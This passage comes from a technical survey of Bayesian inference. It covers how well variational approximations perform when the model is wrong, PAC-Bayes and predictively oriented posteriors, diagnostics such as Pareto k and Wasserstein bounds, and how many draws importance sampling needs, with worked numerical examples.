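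The two posterior forecasts therefore converge to each other, but both stay a fixed distance from the truth. Wang and Blei conclude that an analyst who cares about prediction should improve the model before the approximation. In simulations, they fitted a Poisson model to overdispersed counts and a ten-topic model to documents with fifteen topics. Variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo came similarly close to θ* and predicted about equally well, though for the topic model this required at least 200 documents. The theorem is asymptotic and assumes that the optimiser finds the global optimum.

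V̂ is narrower than Q, but its intervals are not necessarily worse. If the model for the correlated pair overstates the noise variance by a factor of 5.3, the exact posterior's intervals are 2.3 times too wide and the mean-field intervals happen to be right. Wang and Blei regard neither distribution as reliable for quantifying uncertainty when the model is wrong.

The rate that Mildner and colleagues prove for bounded divergences holds for every prior. If the objective is n times the average loss plus 1/β times a divergence that never exceeds M, changing V can change the second term by at most M/β, whatever the prior. The minimiser's average loss on the data is therefore within M/(nβ) of the smallest possible.

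In the running example, with 24 observations and the prior N(0, 1), most of the uncertainty can disappear. This happens when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the divergence is total variation, β = 1 and the family is unrestricted. Moving a unit of prior mass from θ to the best-fitting value, 1.04, adds 1 to the divergence and reduces the expected loss by 12(θ − 1.04)². The minimiser keeps the prior where this reduction is below 1, between 0.75 and 1.33, and moves all other mass to the single point 1.04, which ends up with 87% of the total. Mildner and colleagues suggest multiplying the total variation by a constant times √n to prevent over-concentration. With the constant equal to 1, the point still gets 70%.

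PAC-Bayes arguments also cover models that can be simulated but whose likelihood cannot be computed. For such models, approximate Bayesian computation favours parameters whose simulated data have summaries close to those of the observed data. Ridgway (2017), in *Probably approximate Bayesian computation*, weights each pair of a parameter and a simulated data set by $e^{-\lambda d}$, where d is the distance between the simulated and observed summaries. This is a Gibbs posterior with d as the loss, so the guarantee does not require a true model. Let θ* be the parameter whose expected summaries are closest to the true ones. The method's distance exceeds that of θ* by at most the sum of sampling terms, a term that usually grows with λ, and 2/λ times the logarithm of one over the prior probability of a neighbourhood of θ*. Ridgway assumes that d concentrates exponentially fast around its mean,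 as it does when the summaries are averages of bounded quantities.

### Small divergences with wrong means

None of this bounds the error in a reported mean or standard deviation. Huggins and colleagues showed that KL(V‖Q) alone cannot bound it. Besides the earlier example of a heavy-tailed posterior, where the variance is wrong, they give one where the mean is wrong.

The posterior Q is a Weibull distribution with shape k, and V is one with shape k/2, both with scale 1. The variable $\theta^{k/2}$ has an exponential distribution under V and a Weibull distribution with shape 2 under Q, and neither distribution depends on k. Since an invertible transformation leaves the KL divergence unchanged, KL(V‖Q) is 0.88 nats for every k.

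| Shape k | Posterior mean | Mean of V | Error in posterior standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 24 | 4.9 |
| 1/4 | 24 | 40,320 | 202 |

The chi-squared divergence does not control the error either. One plus χ²(Q‖V) is 1.48 for every k, and the density ratio dQ/dV never exceeds 2. V is therefore an excellent proposal for importance sampling, and weighting its draws would soon give the right mean, but using V in place of the posterior could give a mean that is wrong by any amount.

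### From two bounds on the evidence to a bound on the error

Rescaling θ changes the error in a mean but not divergences built from density ratios. Huggins and colleagues therefore bound the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance over all ways of moving the mass. If W₂(V, Q) is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε, and so do the standard deviations of each coordinate.

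Their bound on W₂ has two stages.

1. **Bound a divergence.** The evidence lower bound (ELBO) of any distribution U is at most ln Z, where Z is the evidence. The chi-squared upper bound (CUBO) is at least ln Z. It is half the logarithm of the average under V of the squared weight, where the weight is prior density times likelihood divided by the density of V. Since the weight equals Z dQ/dV, CUBO(V) equals ln Z + ½D₂(Q‖V), and therefore

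$$D_2(Q\|V) \le 2\,\{\mathrm{CUBO}(V) - \mathrm{ELBO}(U)\}.$$

2. **Restore the scale.** For any fixed point c,

$$W_2(V,Q) \le 2\,\big(E_V\|\theta-c\|^4\big)^{1/4}\,\big(e^{D_2(Q\|V)}-1\big)^{1/4}.$$

The second stage follows from leaving the mass shared by V and Q in place, moving only the excess, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The fourth moment of V provides the missing scale. In the Weibull example with k = ¼, this moment is about 2.6 × 10³⁵, so the bound is correctly too large to be reassuring.

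The bound can be very loose for good approximations too. Suppose V = N(1, 0.05) approximates the posterior N(1, 0.04) of the running example. The chi-squared divergence is only 0.021, but its fourth root is 0.38. The resulting bound on W₂ is 0.22, while the true distance is 0.024 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.2. Halving the bound would require a divergence sixteen times smaller.

### The Pareto k diagnostic

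Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, judge V̂ by how well it would serve as a proposal. The analyst draws S values from V̂, computes their weights and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ones. The fit uses the smaller of S/5 and 3√S weights, which is 300 for 10,000 draws. The fitted shape parameter k̂ describes how heavy the tail is. For positive k, the probability of a weight above u falls roughly like $u^{-1/k}$, so moments of order below 1/k are finite. The Rényi divergence from V̂ to Q therefore becomes infinite at order 1/k. The chi-squared divergence is infinite when k exceeds ½.

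Yao and colleagues propose these thresholds:

| Estimated k | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | V̂ is close enough; weight its draws to improve it further |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | V̂ is imperfect but usable with weighting |
| Above 0.7 | Unreliable; change the approximation or use Markov chain Monte Carlo |

The weighting follows *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which replaces the largest weights with their expected values under the fitted curve. This reduces the variance and adds a little bias. The true k cannot exceed 1 because the weights have a finite mean, but estimates of k from a finite sample can.

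For two jointly normal parameters with correlation ρ > 0, the mean-field approximation that minimises KL(V‖Q) has k = ρ. At the threshold of 0.7, the standard deviations of V̂ are therefore 29% too small. A k̂ just below 0.7 does not mean that V̂ itself is accurate, which is why the recommendation to weight the draws matters.

In experiments by Yao and colleagues, k̂ detected several kinds of failure. For a linear regression with 100 coefficients and 10,000 observations, k̂ was 0.61 with a strict stopping tolerance for the optimiser and 4.4 with the default. In logistic regressions with increasingly correlated covariates, the errors jumped near k̂ = 0.7, but the predictive score on new data kept improving and so did not reveal the problem. A cancer classifier with 7,129 features and 72 patients took minutes to fit by variational inference and hours by Markov chain Monte Carlo, but k̂ for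 the variational fit was 9.8.

Like the effective sample size, k̂ can't detect a region that the draws never reach. If V̂ matches one narrow peak of the posterior exactly and misses another that holds 20% of the mass, every draw has the same weight and k̂ doesn't reveal the error. The bound of Huggins and colleagues fails in the same way when the analyst estimates it by simulation, because the estimated CUBO and ELBO are equal. Yao and colleagues recommend starting the optimiser from several widely spread points.

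They also warn against computing k for one parameter at a time, because a single-parameter k is never larger than the joint k and can be very small when the approximation is too wide. Their second diagnostic checks the centre of the approximation by drawing parameters from the prior, simulating data, fitting V̂ to each data set and looking for a systematic shift. It tests only average performance, and in the cancer example it detected no bias for a coefficient that V̂ badly underestimated on the real data.

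### Comparing the diagnostics

Huggins and colleagues tested both approaches on two problems, comparing the results with long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs or the exact posterior. The first problem was a model of coaching effects in eight schools. The spread of the school effects is unknown, which makes the parameters dependent in a way that an approximation with independent coordinates cannot represent. Another parameterisation expresses each effect as a multiple of the spread, which removes much of the dependence. The second problem was a regression with two correlated coefficients and 25 observations. All the approximations used Student t distributions, most with 40 degrees of freedom.

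| Fit | Estimated k | Bound on D₂ | Bound on W₂ | Covariance error | Same, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, original form | 0.88 | 14 | 983 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| Schools, second form | 0.55 | 1.6 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Schools, second form, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.40 | 3.8 | 29 | 1.3 | 0.32 |
| Regression, independent, KL | 0.92 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Regression, independent, chi-squared | 0.34 | 4.9 | 8.4 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
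| Regression, correlated, KL | −0.93 | 0.006 | 0.39 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

The covariance error is on the scale of a standard deviation, and on that scale the posterior's value is 9.7 for the schools and 0.93 for the regression. In the fifth row, k̂ is comfortably low at 0.34, yet the covariance error is three quarters of the posterior's scale. Weighting reduces it to 0.11. The approximation in the third row has a smaller k̂ than the one in the second because its tails are heavier. It is the worse of the two before weighting and the better afterwards. Huggins and colleagues conclude that k̂ measures how well an approximation works as a proposal for importance sampling, not how well it replaces the posterior.

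The Wasserstein bound is 15 for the second form of the schools model, although the errors in the means, standard deviations and covariance are all below 1. For the regression, it ranks the KL fit ahead of the chi-squared fit, although the chi-squared fit is better on every measure in the table. The estimated CUBO is also unreliable when k̂ is above 0.7, because rare draws then dominate the average of the squared weights.

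In their workflow, the analyst first minimises the CUBO over a heavy-tailed family, which keeps the chi-squared divergence finite. If k̂ exceeds 0.7, the analyst changes the family or the parameterisation. Otherwise, a second optimisation maximises the ELBO, and the two values give the bounds. If the bounds are very small, the analyst can use V̂ directly. If they are moderate, for example a D₂ below 4.6 (a weight variance below 100), the analyst weights the draws.

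### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The threshold of 0.7 has become routine. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) computes k̂ separately for the hidden variable of each observation and accepts its approximation if k̂ is below 0.7. *Reconciling Interpretability with Covariate-Dependent Shape Flexibility in Penalized Transformation Models* (2026) uses the threshold for leave-one-out checks, which measure how well a model predicts each observation when fitted to the others. Weighting the draws from one fit avoids 13,425 refits to Norwegian water data. With 3,000 draws, k̂ exceeded 0.7 for 31 observations in one model and 245 in a more detailed one, with maxima of 1.30 and 2.65. Either an influential observation or a poor variational fit can cause such high values. The paper still treats its ranking of the models as reliable because the winning margin was very large and a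 second criterion agreed.

Other applied work has found k̂ less informative. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) did not find it effective for judging point estimates of supernova distances. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compared methods for penalised regression and found no clear relation between k̂ and the error of predictions relative to Markov chain Monte Carlo. High k̂ values were associated with prediction intervals that were too wide, whereas variational inference is usually criticised for intervals that are too narrow.

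*Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, 2026) uses the good forecasts of a variational approximation to correct its uncertainty estimates. Each run of the algorithm repeatedly draws a future observation from the current forecast, adds it to the data and updates the approximation, then records the parameter value that the completed data set implies. Many runs give a sample of parameter values. For the mean of a normal distribution, Battaglia proves that this sample converges to the exact posterior, while a gap remains for the best mean-field approximation. This happens because the forecast depends mainly on the noise in the observations, including its correlations, and only slightly on the posterior's width. The simulated data therefore have nearly the right correlations even when the approximation has none. In experiments on linear, logistic and hierarchical regressions, the method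 recovered much of the dependence that the mean-field approximation missed, often with less computation than Markov chain Monte Carlo.

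## Predicting well with a wrong model, from 2016

Wang and Blei advised forecasters with a wrong model to improve the model before improving the approximation. Other authors have kept the wrong model and changed the criterion for choosing the posterior. Their work grew out of a link between PAC-Bayes bounds and the evidence.

### The evidence as a generalisation bound

Let the loss of θ on an observation x be the negative log-likelihood, −ln p_θ(x), and let r(θ) be its average over the data. Catoni's linear bound with β = 1 then depends on Q only through Zellner's objective, $n\,E_Q[r] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, which the Bayesian posterior minimises at the value −ln Z. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, used this fact, which they credit to Zhang and Grünwald, to compare models. If the loss always lies between a and b, then with probability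 at least 1 − δ the posterior satisfies

$$E_Q[R] \le a + \frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Big\{1 - e^{a}(Z\delta)^{1/n}\Big\}.$$

The right side falls as Z rises, so the model with the highest evidence has the lowest bound. Bayesians already preferred such models, and the bound justifies the preference without assuming that any model is true.

In one experiment, Germain and colleagues fitted polynomials of degrees 1 through 7 to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The KL term grew with every degree, while the average loss fell sharply from degree 2 to 3 and only slightly afterwards. The evidence was highest at degree 3, and the loss on 1,000 new points tended to rise beyond degree 4.

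The equivalence depends on the form of the bound. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that McAllester's 1999 bound contains the square root of the KL divergence, so it can rank models differently from the marginal likelihood. At β = 1, the linear bound derived with Hoeffding's inequality contains the term (b − a)²/8, which does not shrink as n grows. Setting β = 1/√n makes this term vanish as n grows, but the minimiser is then a tempered posterior. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes that the version of the bound that matches Bayes' rule does not converge.

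Normal log-likelihoods are unbounded, and the proof that Germain and colleagues give for such losses has a gap. It treats the n deviations between loss and expected loss as independent when θ comes from the prior, but they all share the same θ. In the running example, the exponential average that the proof needs is infinite from n = 2. Zhang's inequality avoids the problem. If the true mean is 1, it gives

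$$E_Q[R] \le -\frac{1}{n}\ln(Z\delta) + 0.153 + \tfrac14 E_Q\big[(\theta-1)^2\big].$$

The last term vanishes as data accumulate, and the 0.153 remains.

### The loss of an average forecast

These bounds limit E_Q[R], the expected loss of a forecaster who draws one θ from the posterior and predicts with p_θ. A Bayesian forecaster instead averages the densities. Since the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

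$$-\ln\int p_\theta(x)\,Q(d\theta) \le -\int \ln p_\theta(x)\,Q(d\theta).$$

The right side, the single-parameter loss, can be much larger than the left.

In the earlier example, the true distribution is N(0, 4) and the model is N(θ, 1). Putting all the mass on θ = 0, the best single value, gives an expected log loss of 2.92 nats per observation. If θ has the distribution N(0, 3), the averaged forecast is exactly N(0, 4), and its loss is 2.11 nats, the least any forecast can achieve. But single draws from N(0, 3) have an average loss of 4.42 nats, so minimizing a bound on the single-parameter loss leads to the worse forecast.

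Divergence from the prior does not explain this preference, because N(0, 3), which predicts better, is also closer to the prior. With the prior N(0, 1), its divergence is 0.45 nats, while that of the ordinary posterior after 1,000 observations is about 2.95 nats.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proved that the distribution with the smallest single-parameter loss also gives the best averaged forecast only if no mixture beats the best single parameter θ*. One can check this by moving a little mass from θ* to another θ. The expected loss of the mixture then changes at the rate

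$$1 - E_G\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(X)}{p_{\theta^*}(X)}\right].$$

Because the log loss is convex in the mixture, θ* is optimal exactly when this rate is non-negative for every θ, which is the SafeBayes condition at η = 1. Here the rate is negative for every θ other than 0. If the true distribution were N(0, ¼), narrower than the model, the condition would hold, and averaging could not improve on θ*.

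### Variance terms and several draws

Masegosa tightened Jensen's inequality by subtracting a variance from the single-parameter loss:

$$V(Q) = E_G\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\sim Q}\,p_\theta(X)}{2\max_\theta p_\theta(X)^2}\right].$$

This term is large when parameter values that fit the data assign different probabilities to the same observation. To turn the result into a PAC-Bayes bound, Masegosa writes the variance as an average over pairs of independent draws from Q. The KL divergence for a pair is twice that for a single draw, but the proof can also use twice the multiplier, so the KL term does not change.

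Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC$^m$-Bayes*, average the densities of m draws before taking the logarithm. Their objective is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p_{\theta_j}(x_i)\right] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\beta n}.$$

At m = 1 this is the ordinary linear objective, and the first term falls towards the loss of the averaged forecast as m grows. The KL divergence for m draws is m KL(Q‖P), and the proof again cancels the factor m. Both bounds also contain a term that depends on the unknown true distribution but not on Q, so an analyst can minimise the bounds over Q but cannot calculate their values.

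The table compares the objectives in the N(0, 4) example, in nats per observation and without the KL term.

| Distribution of θ | Single parameter | Minus Masegosa's variance | Two draws | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass on 0 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| N(0, 0.64) | 3.24 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.39 |
| N(0, 3) | 4.42 | 4.36 | 3.07 | 2.11 |

For any distribution of θ, the variance term offsets at most 37% of the loss added by spreading the mass, so θ = 0 is still the best choice. With two draws, some spread already helps. The best variance for a normal distribution centred at 0 is then about 0.64, and it moves closer to 3 with more draws.

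Masegosa's experiments also used a larger variance term, for which he had no PAC-Bayes bound. In one experiment, 100 points were scattered around a straight line with noise of standard deviation 5, but the model assumed a standard deviation of 1. (The caption gives 5 as the variance, which does not fit the reported losses.) The loss on new data was 13.09 nats for ordinary Bayes, 10.56 with the first variance term and 7.89 with the larger one. A forecast with the right noise level would have had a loss of 3.03 nats, so the larger term removed about half of the excess loss.

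Ensembles, which average a few fitted models, did better on data from two overlapping sine curves. The loss was 4.00 for an ensemble trained with the larger term and 18.79 for ordinary variational inference. When the model was correct, however, the ensembles had a loss of about 2.5 nats, compared with 1.42 for ordinary variational inference. Results on images were mixed, and none of the variational methods beat a single fitted model at classifying CIFAR-10 photographs.

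Morningstar and colleagues drew five observations from a mixture of two well-separated normal distributions and fitted a single normal with too small a variance. The forecast's KL divergence from the truth was 9.6 bits for ordinary Bayes and 0.38 bits for their objective as m goes to infinity. With unlimited data, ordinary Bayes would still be 10.0 bits away. They then fitted neural networks to three regression problems with 10,000 points each.

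| Error in the model | Ordinary variational inference | Masegosa's larger variance term | Several draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise too small | 46.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise level varies | 20.33 | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Two curves instead of one | 14.21 | 11.57 | 0.15 |

The entries are KL divergences between the true and forecast distributions. Morningstar and colleagues chose these problems to expose the gap in Jensen's inequality, so the results show how large the gain can be rather than its typical size. On the more realistic task of predicting the bottom half of an image from the top half, performance improved with m but levelled off or declined as m approached the number of images in a training batch.

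### Predictively oriented posteriors

One can also score the averaged forecast directly and let Q be any distribution. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, define the posterior as the minimiser of

$$\frac{\lambda_n}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n S(P_Q,x_i) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

Here P_Q is the forecast averaged over Q, λ_n sets the weight of the data, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as the log loss. A proper scoring rule is a forecast loss whose expected value is smallest when the forecast is the true distribution. In 2024 Lai and Yao proposed a related method that restricts Q to a convenient family and can also penalise Q's distance from the ordinary posterior. Shen and others used a special case in 2025 for deterministic simulators.

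McLatchie and colleagues set λ_n to about √n and compare the result with the Gibbs posterior for the same score.

1. If the model is correct, the expected error of the new forecast exceeds that of the Gibbs forecast by at most order (ln n)/√n.
2. If some mixture beats every single parameter, the new forecast has the smaller expected error once n is large enough, and approaches the best mixture.
3. If some mixture equals the truth, as in the N(0, 4) example, the forecast converges to the truth. Its prediction intervals then have the right coverage in the limit.

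These results require the average score on the data to be close to its expectation for all mixtures at once. Bounded scores satisfy this at the rate (ln n)/√n, but the log loss needs further restrictions. The theorems give rates without usable constants, so an analyst cannot use them to determine how many observations are enough.

The new posterior has no explicit density because the score depends on the whole of Q. Jewson lists, among the reasons for the KL term in Bayes' rule, that updating on two batches of data in turn gives the same posterior as updating on both at once. The new posterior lacks this property, and the analyst cannot compute the next posterior from the current one and a new observation alone.

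McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, solve the computational problem by replacing Q with m parameter values, called particles. Under the log loss, their joint distribution has density proportional to

$$\prod_{i=1}^n\left\{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p_{\theta_j}(x_i)\right\}^{\alpha}\prod_{j=1}^m \pi(\theta_j), \qquad \alpha = \frac{m\lambda_n}{n},$$

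where π is the prior density. This is a tempered posterior for a mixture of m equally weighted models, which standard Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample. The KL divergence between the distribution of one particle and the exact predictively oriented posterior is at most of order λ_n/m.

For α below 1, the tempered-posterior argument gives a bound on the forecast's error with weaker conditions than the 2025 theorems need. If Q* is the best mixing distribution, then

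$$E_{\text{data}}\big[D_\alpha(P_{\bar Q}\|G)\big] \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left\{\mathrm{KL}(G\|P_{Q^*}) + \frac Cm\right\} + \frac{m\,\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\|P)}{n(1-\alpha)},$$

where Q̄ is the average distribution of the particles and C is a constant. Each particle pays its own KL cost, so a larger m reduces the approximation error but increases the information term. With m of order √n, both fall like 1/√n. The bound has the same weakness as its predecessor, a Rényi divergence on the left and KL on the right, unless some mixture equals the truth.

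McLatchie and colleagues tested the method on crime counts from 85 regions of France in the 1830s. With 16 particles, it already predicted left-out regions significantly better than ordinary Bayes. A sampler that updates the particles in parallel took about two minutes to produce 4,000 draws with 256 particles, while a general-purpose method took about four hours. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the objective to distributions over functions.

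### What the spread of the parameter means

Masegosa attributes the ordinary posterior's poor forecasts to its concentration, but for parameter inference concentration can be exactly what the analyst wants. In the N(0, 4) example, 10,000 observations locate the true mean to within about ±0.04. The predictively oriented posterior approaches N(0, 3), whose 95% interval is ±3.4 however many observations there are. An analyst who reads it as uncertainty about the mean would be badly misled. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, stress that uncertainty about parameters and uncertainty about future observations are relevant to different questions and need different checks.

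*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* interprets the weight on a parameter value as the share of the data that this value describes best. This fits a regression in which a coefficient is 2 for half the observations and −2 for the other half. But if the data are N(0, 4) because the noise is larger than assumed, θ does not vary. Separate observations cannot show whether θ varies or the noise is larger, since either can produce N(0, 4).

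*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) fits a straight line to data from a sine curve and shows that the ordinary posterior becomes more certain of the wrong line as n grows from 15 to 250. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues studied a nuclear-scattering problem in which the ordinary 68% prediction interval covered only half the observations. The predictively oriented posterior gave wider forecasts, and its range for the softness of the nuclear surface matched historical estimates of 0.6 to 0.8 femtometres. The agreement is encouraging, but that range also reflects how badly the model fits, so it is not a confidence interval for a physical constant.

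The spread of θ can also mislead forecasters, because the objective scores observations one at a time. The average of 100 future observations from N(0, 4) has standard deviation 0.2. A simulation that draws one θ from N(0, 3) and uses it for all 100 observations gives a standard deviation of 1.73. Drawing a new θ for each observation gives the correct 0.2.

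## The tail of the density ratio as the exact sampling cost, from 2023

An analyst who replaces the ordinary posterior with a tempered or predictively oriented one still has to compute averages under it. For importance sampling, exp(KL) and the second moment of the weights gave two estimates of the number of draws needed, and with twenty parameters they left a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸. Recent work instead uses the probability, under the target Q, that the density ratio w = dQ/dP exceeds a level M, as a function of M.

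### One rare region

Suppose Q puts mass 0.1 on a region A where the density ratio is 1,000, and spreads the other 0.9 in proportion to the reference distribution P. Then P(A) is 0.0001, and the ratio is about 0.9 everywhere else. The KL divergence is 0.1 ln 1,000 + 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.60 nats, so exp(KL) is about 1.8. Yet 100 draws from P miss A with probability 0.99. When they do, every weight is about 0.9, so the average weight is 10% too low, and the estimate of Q(A) is 0 instead of 0.1.

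As in the earlier example of one special point among a million, ln w does not concentrate and the effective sample size does not reveal the problem. For this pair, the error bound in Chatterjee and Diaconis's KL theorem becomes small only at about 550,000 draws.

Another target with the same KL divergence can need far fewer draws. If P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(1.09, 1), the divergence is again 0.60 nats, but the standard error of the average weight reaches 5% with 920 draws, compared with 40,000 for the two-region target.

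The chi-squared divergence can err in the other direction, overstating the number of draws needed. If Q puts a millionth of its mass on a region where the ratio is 10¹², the second moment of the weights is about a million, and a standard error of 5% takes 400 million draws. But if no draw lands in that region, the average weight is underestimated by only about one part in a million.

### A necessary and sufficient condition

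Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for the estimate to converge. They consider a sequence of problems, each with its own P, Q and number of draws N, where N goes to infinity. The average weight $\frac1N\sum_i w(\theta_i)$ is the estimate of the normalising constant divided by its true value, so it should be close to one. It converges to one in probability if and only if

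$$\frac{w(\theta)}{N} \to 0 \quad\text{in probability, for } \theta \text{ drawn from } Q.$$

The draws come from P, but the condition concerns the density ratio at a typical draw from Q. Beh and colleagues deduce this condition from a general limit theorem for sums of small independent terms, though an elementary argument also works.

**The condition is sufficient.** Cut the weights off at N.

1. The probability that any of the N weights exceeds N is at most N·P(w > N). Since w is above N on this region, P(w > N) ≤ Q(w > N)/N, so the probability is at most Q(w > N), which tends to zero.
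2. Set the weights above N to zero. Their mean becomes Q(w ≤ N), which tends to one.
3. The variance of the average is then at most $\frac1N E_P[w^2;\,w\le N] = E_Q[w/N;\,w\le N]$. This is an average of a bounded quantity that tends to zero in probability, so it tends to zero too.

To show that the condition is necessary, suppose it fails. Then, for some c > 0 and a > 0, the probability Q(w > cN) stays above a along some subsequence.

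1. The weights have mean one under P, so a single weight exceeds cN with probability at most 1/(cN). For large N, the chance that none of the N weights does is therefore at least about e^(−1/c).
2. If none does, the average weight has a mean of at most about 1 − a.
3. By Markov's inequality, it then stays below 1 − a/2 with a probability that does not vanish. The estimate therefore does not converge to one.

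In the two-region example, suppose the ratio on A is R instead of 1,000, and R grows while Q(A) stays at 0.1. The condition requires N to grow faster than R, but the KL divergence grows only like 0.1 ln R. At R = 10¹⁰, exp(KL) is about 9, while the analyst needs far more than 10¹⁰ draws.

The reason is that an average can differ from a typical value. N is much larger than exp(KL) when the average of ln(w/N) under Q is very negative. The exact condition requires ln(w/N) itself to be very negative for almost every draw from Q. Beh and colleagues show that only large values of w can cause a discrepancy, because the negative part of ln w never averages more than 1 under Q. They also show that the estimate always converges if ln N grows faster than the KL divergence. This result needs no assumption about concentration, but it can require far more draws than necessary.

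### Inside the window around exp(KL)

The new condition determines whether the estimate converges for sample sizes that the KL theorem leaves open, which lie in a window around exp(KL) whose width depends on the spread of ln w. Suppose this spread is of order s, where s goes to infinity more slowly than the KL divergence, and (ln w − KL)/s has a limiting distribution under Q. With N = exp(KL + cs) draws, the estimate converges if the limiting variable is always below c, and fails to converge if it exceeds c with positive probability.

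For many independent parameters, the limiting distribution is normal and so has no upper bound. The estimate therefore fails for every fixed c, and N must be exp(KL + t) with t growing faster than s. By the same truncation argument, the average weight converges to the probability that a standard normal variable is below c. The estimate of the normalising constant is therefore about half the true value at N = exp(KL), 84% of it when log N is one standard deviation above KL, and 98% when log N is two above.

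With d copies of the running example, the standard deviation of ln w is 0.71√d. At d = 100, going from 50% to 98% multiplies the required number of draws by about 1.4 million. For large d, a number of draws equal to the second moment of the weights is more than enough, because the second moment exceeds exp(KL) by a factor of exp(0.154d).

Beh and colleagues developed the condition for rare events, taking Q to be the original distribution conditioned on the event. For the event that a standard normal variable exceeds a high threshold, their proposal P is the normal distribution with the same mean and variance as Q. As the threshold rises, KL(Q‖P) tends to ½ ln(2π/e) = 0.42 nats. The estimate is therefore consistent for any number of draws that grows without bound as the event becomes rarer, whereas plain simulation needs many more draws than one over the event's probability.

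However, this proposal has thinner tails than the target, and the variance of the weights is infinite. For very high thresholds, the probability under the target that the density ratio exceeds N is 0.5% at N = 100, 0.16% at 10,000 and 0.06% at a million, declining more slowly than any power of N. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain simulation may converge faster once both methods converge. Reaching that point for a threshold of 10 would take more than 10²³ draws, so the conjecture matters mainly for only moderately rare events.

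### Coverage and the cost of the normalising constant

A convergence condition does not give a number of draws for a given accuracy. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, supply one. "Partition function" is the physicists' name for a normalising constant such as the evidence Z. The analyst can draw from P and evaluate Z·w, which is the likelihood if P is the prior, and wants an estimate of Z within a factor 1 ± ε. Block and Shetty use two functions of a level M:

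$$\mathrm{Cov}_M = Q(w \ge M), \qquad \mathrm{ICov}_M = \int_0^M \mathrm{Cov}_t\,dt = E_Q[\min(w,M)].$$

The coverage, Cov_M, is the target mass on which the ratio is at least M, so a small value is good. The integrated coverage, ICov_M, is the average under Q of the ratio capped at M. Dividing it by M gives the average of min(w/M, 1), which falls towards zero as M grows. The condition of Beh and colleagues is exactly that this quantity, at M = N, tends to zero.

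The upper bound takes an M at which ICov_M/M is at most ε/4. Then a constant times

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac1\delta$$

draws give an estimate within a factor 1 ± ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the two-region example, ICov_M is 0.81 + 0.1M for M between 0.9 and 1,000, and 100.8 from there on. The table leaves out the constants, so M is the level at which ICov_M/M equals ε.

| Tolerance ε | Level M | Draws, M/ε |
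|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.1 | 41 |
| 5% | 2,016 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 10,081 | 1.0 million |

The number of draws needed jumps when the tolerance falls below 10%, because A contains a tenth of Q's mass. An analyst who accepts an error of 20% can ignore A. With a tolerance of 5%, 40,000 draws contain four points in A on average, and the average weight is within the tolerance with probability about 0.8.

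The proof again cuts the weights off, this time at M.

1. The weights below M have a mean of at least 1 − Cov_M and an average square of at most ICov_M.
2. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using both its variance and its largest possible term, gives an error of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{ICov}_M/N} + M/N$. With ICov_M at most εM and N = M/ε, both terms are of order ε.
3. The weights above M can only push the average up, and Markov's inequality shows that they rarely push it up by much.
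4. The analyst splits the draws into groups, averages each group and reports the median. This makes the number of draws grow only like ln(1/δ).

The second step is where the integrated coverage helps. A cruder inequality that used only the cap M would ask for M/ε² draws.

### Why no estimator can do better

The two-region example also explains the lower bound. Suppose that all the draws have the same likelihood ℓ. Q could equal P, in which case Z = ℓ, or there could be an unseen region like A, in which case Z = ℓ/0.9. No number is within 5% of both values, so unless the draws hit A, every estimator must be off by more than 5% in one of the two cases. To be right with probability 0.95 in both cases, an estimator needs at least 29,400 draws.

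Block and Shetty use a family of such pairs to prove that M/ε draws are necessary in the worst case, up to a constant. Their printed construction needs two small corrections. It lowers the ratio outside the rare region by ε, which leaves ℓ itself within the tolerance in both cases. Lowering the ratio by 3ε fixes this. They also give the target mass of the rare region as the region's probability under P, but the mass is about as large as the dip. With the correct value, the upper and lower bounds match for every region whose probability under P is at most of order ε².

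The theory also covers averages of a positive function g. The relevant target is then Q reweighted by g, so the number of draws needed depends on g, Q and P together. Estimating Q(A) in the example to within 5% of its value takes about 4 million draws, because the analyst needs about 400 points from A. Block and Shetty suggest choosing proposals that make the integrated coverage of this reweighted target small, instead of minimising the variance.

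Analysts can rarely calculate the coverage, since it is a probability under Q. They can therefore use the theorems to see how the number of samples needed depends on the tail, but not to decide when to stop sampling.

### What each divergence can promise

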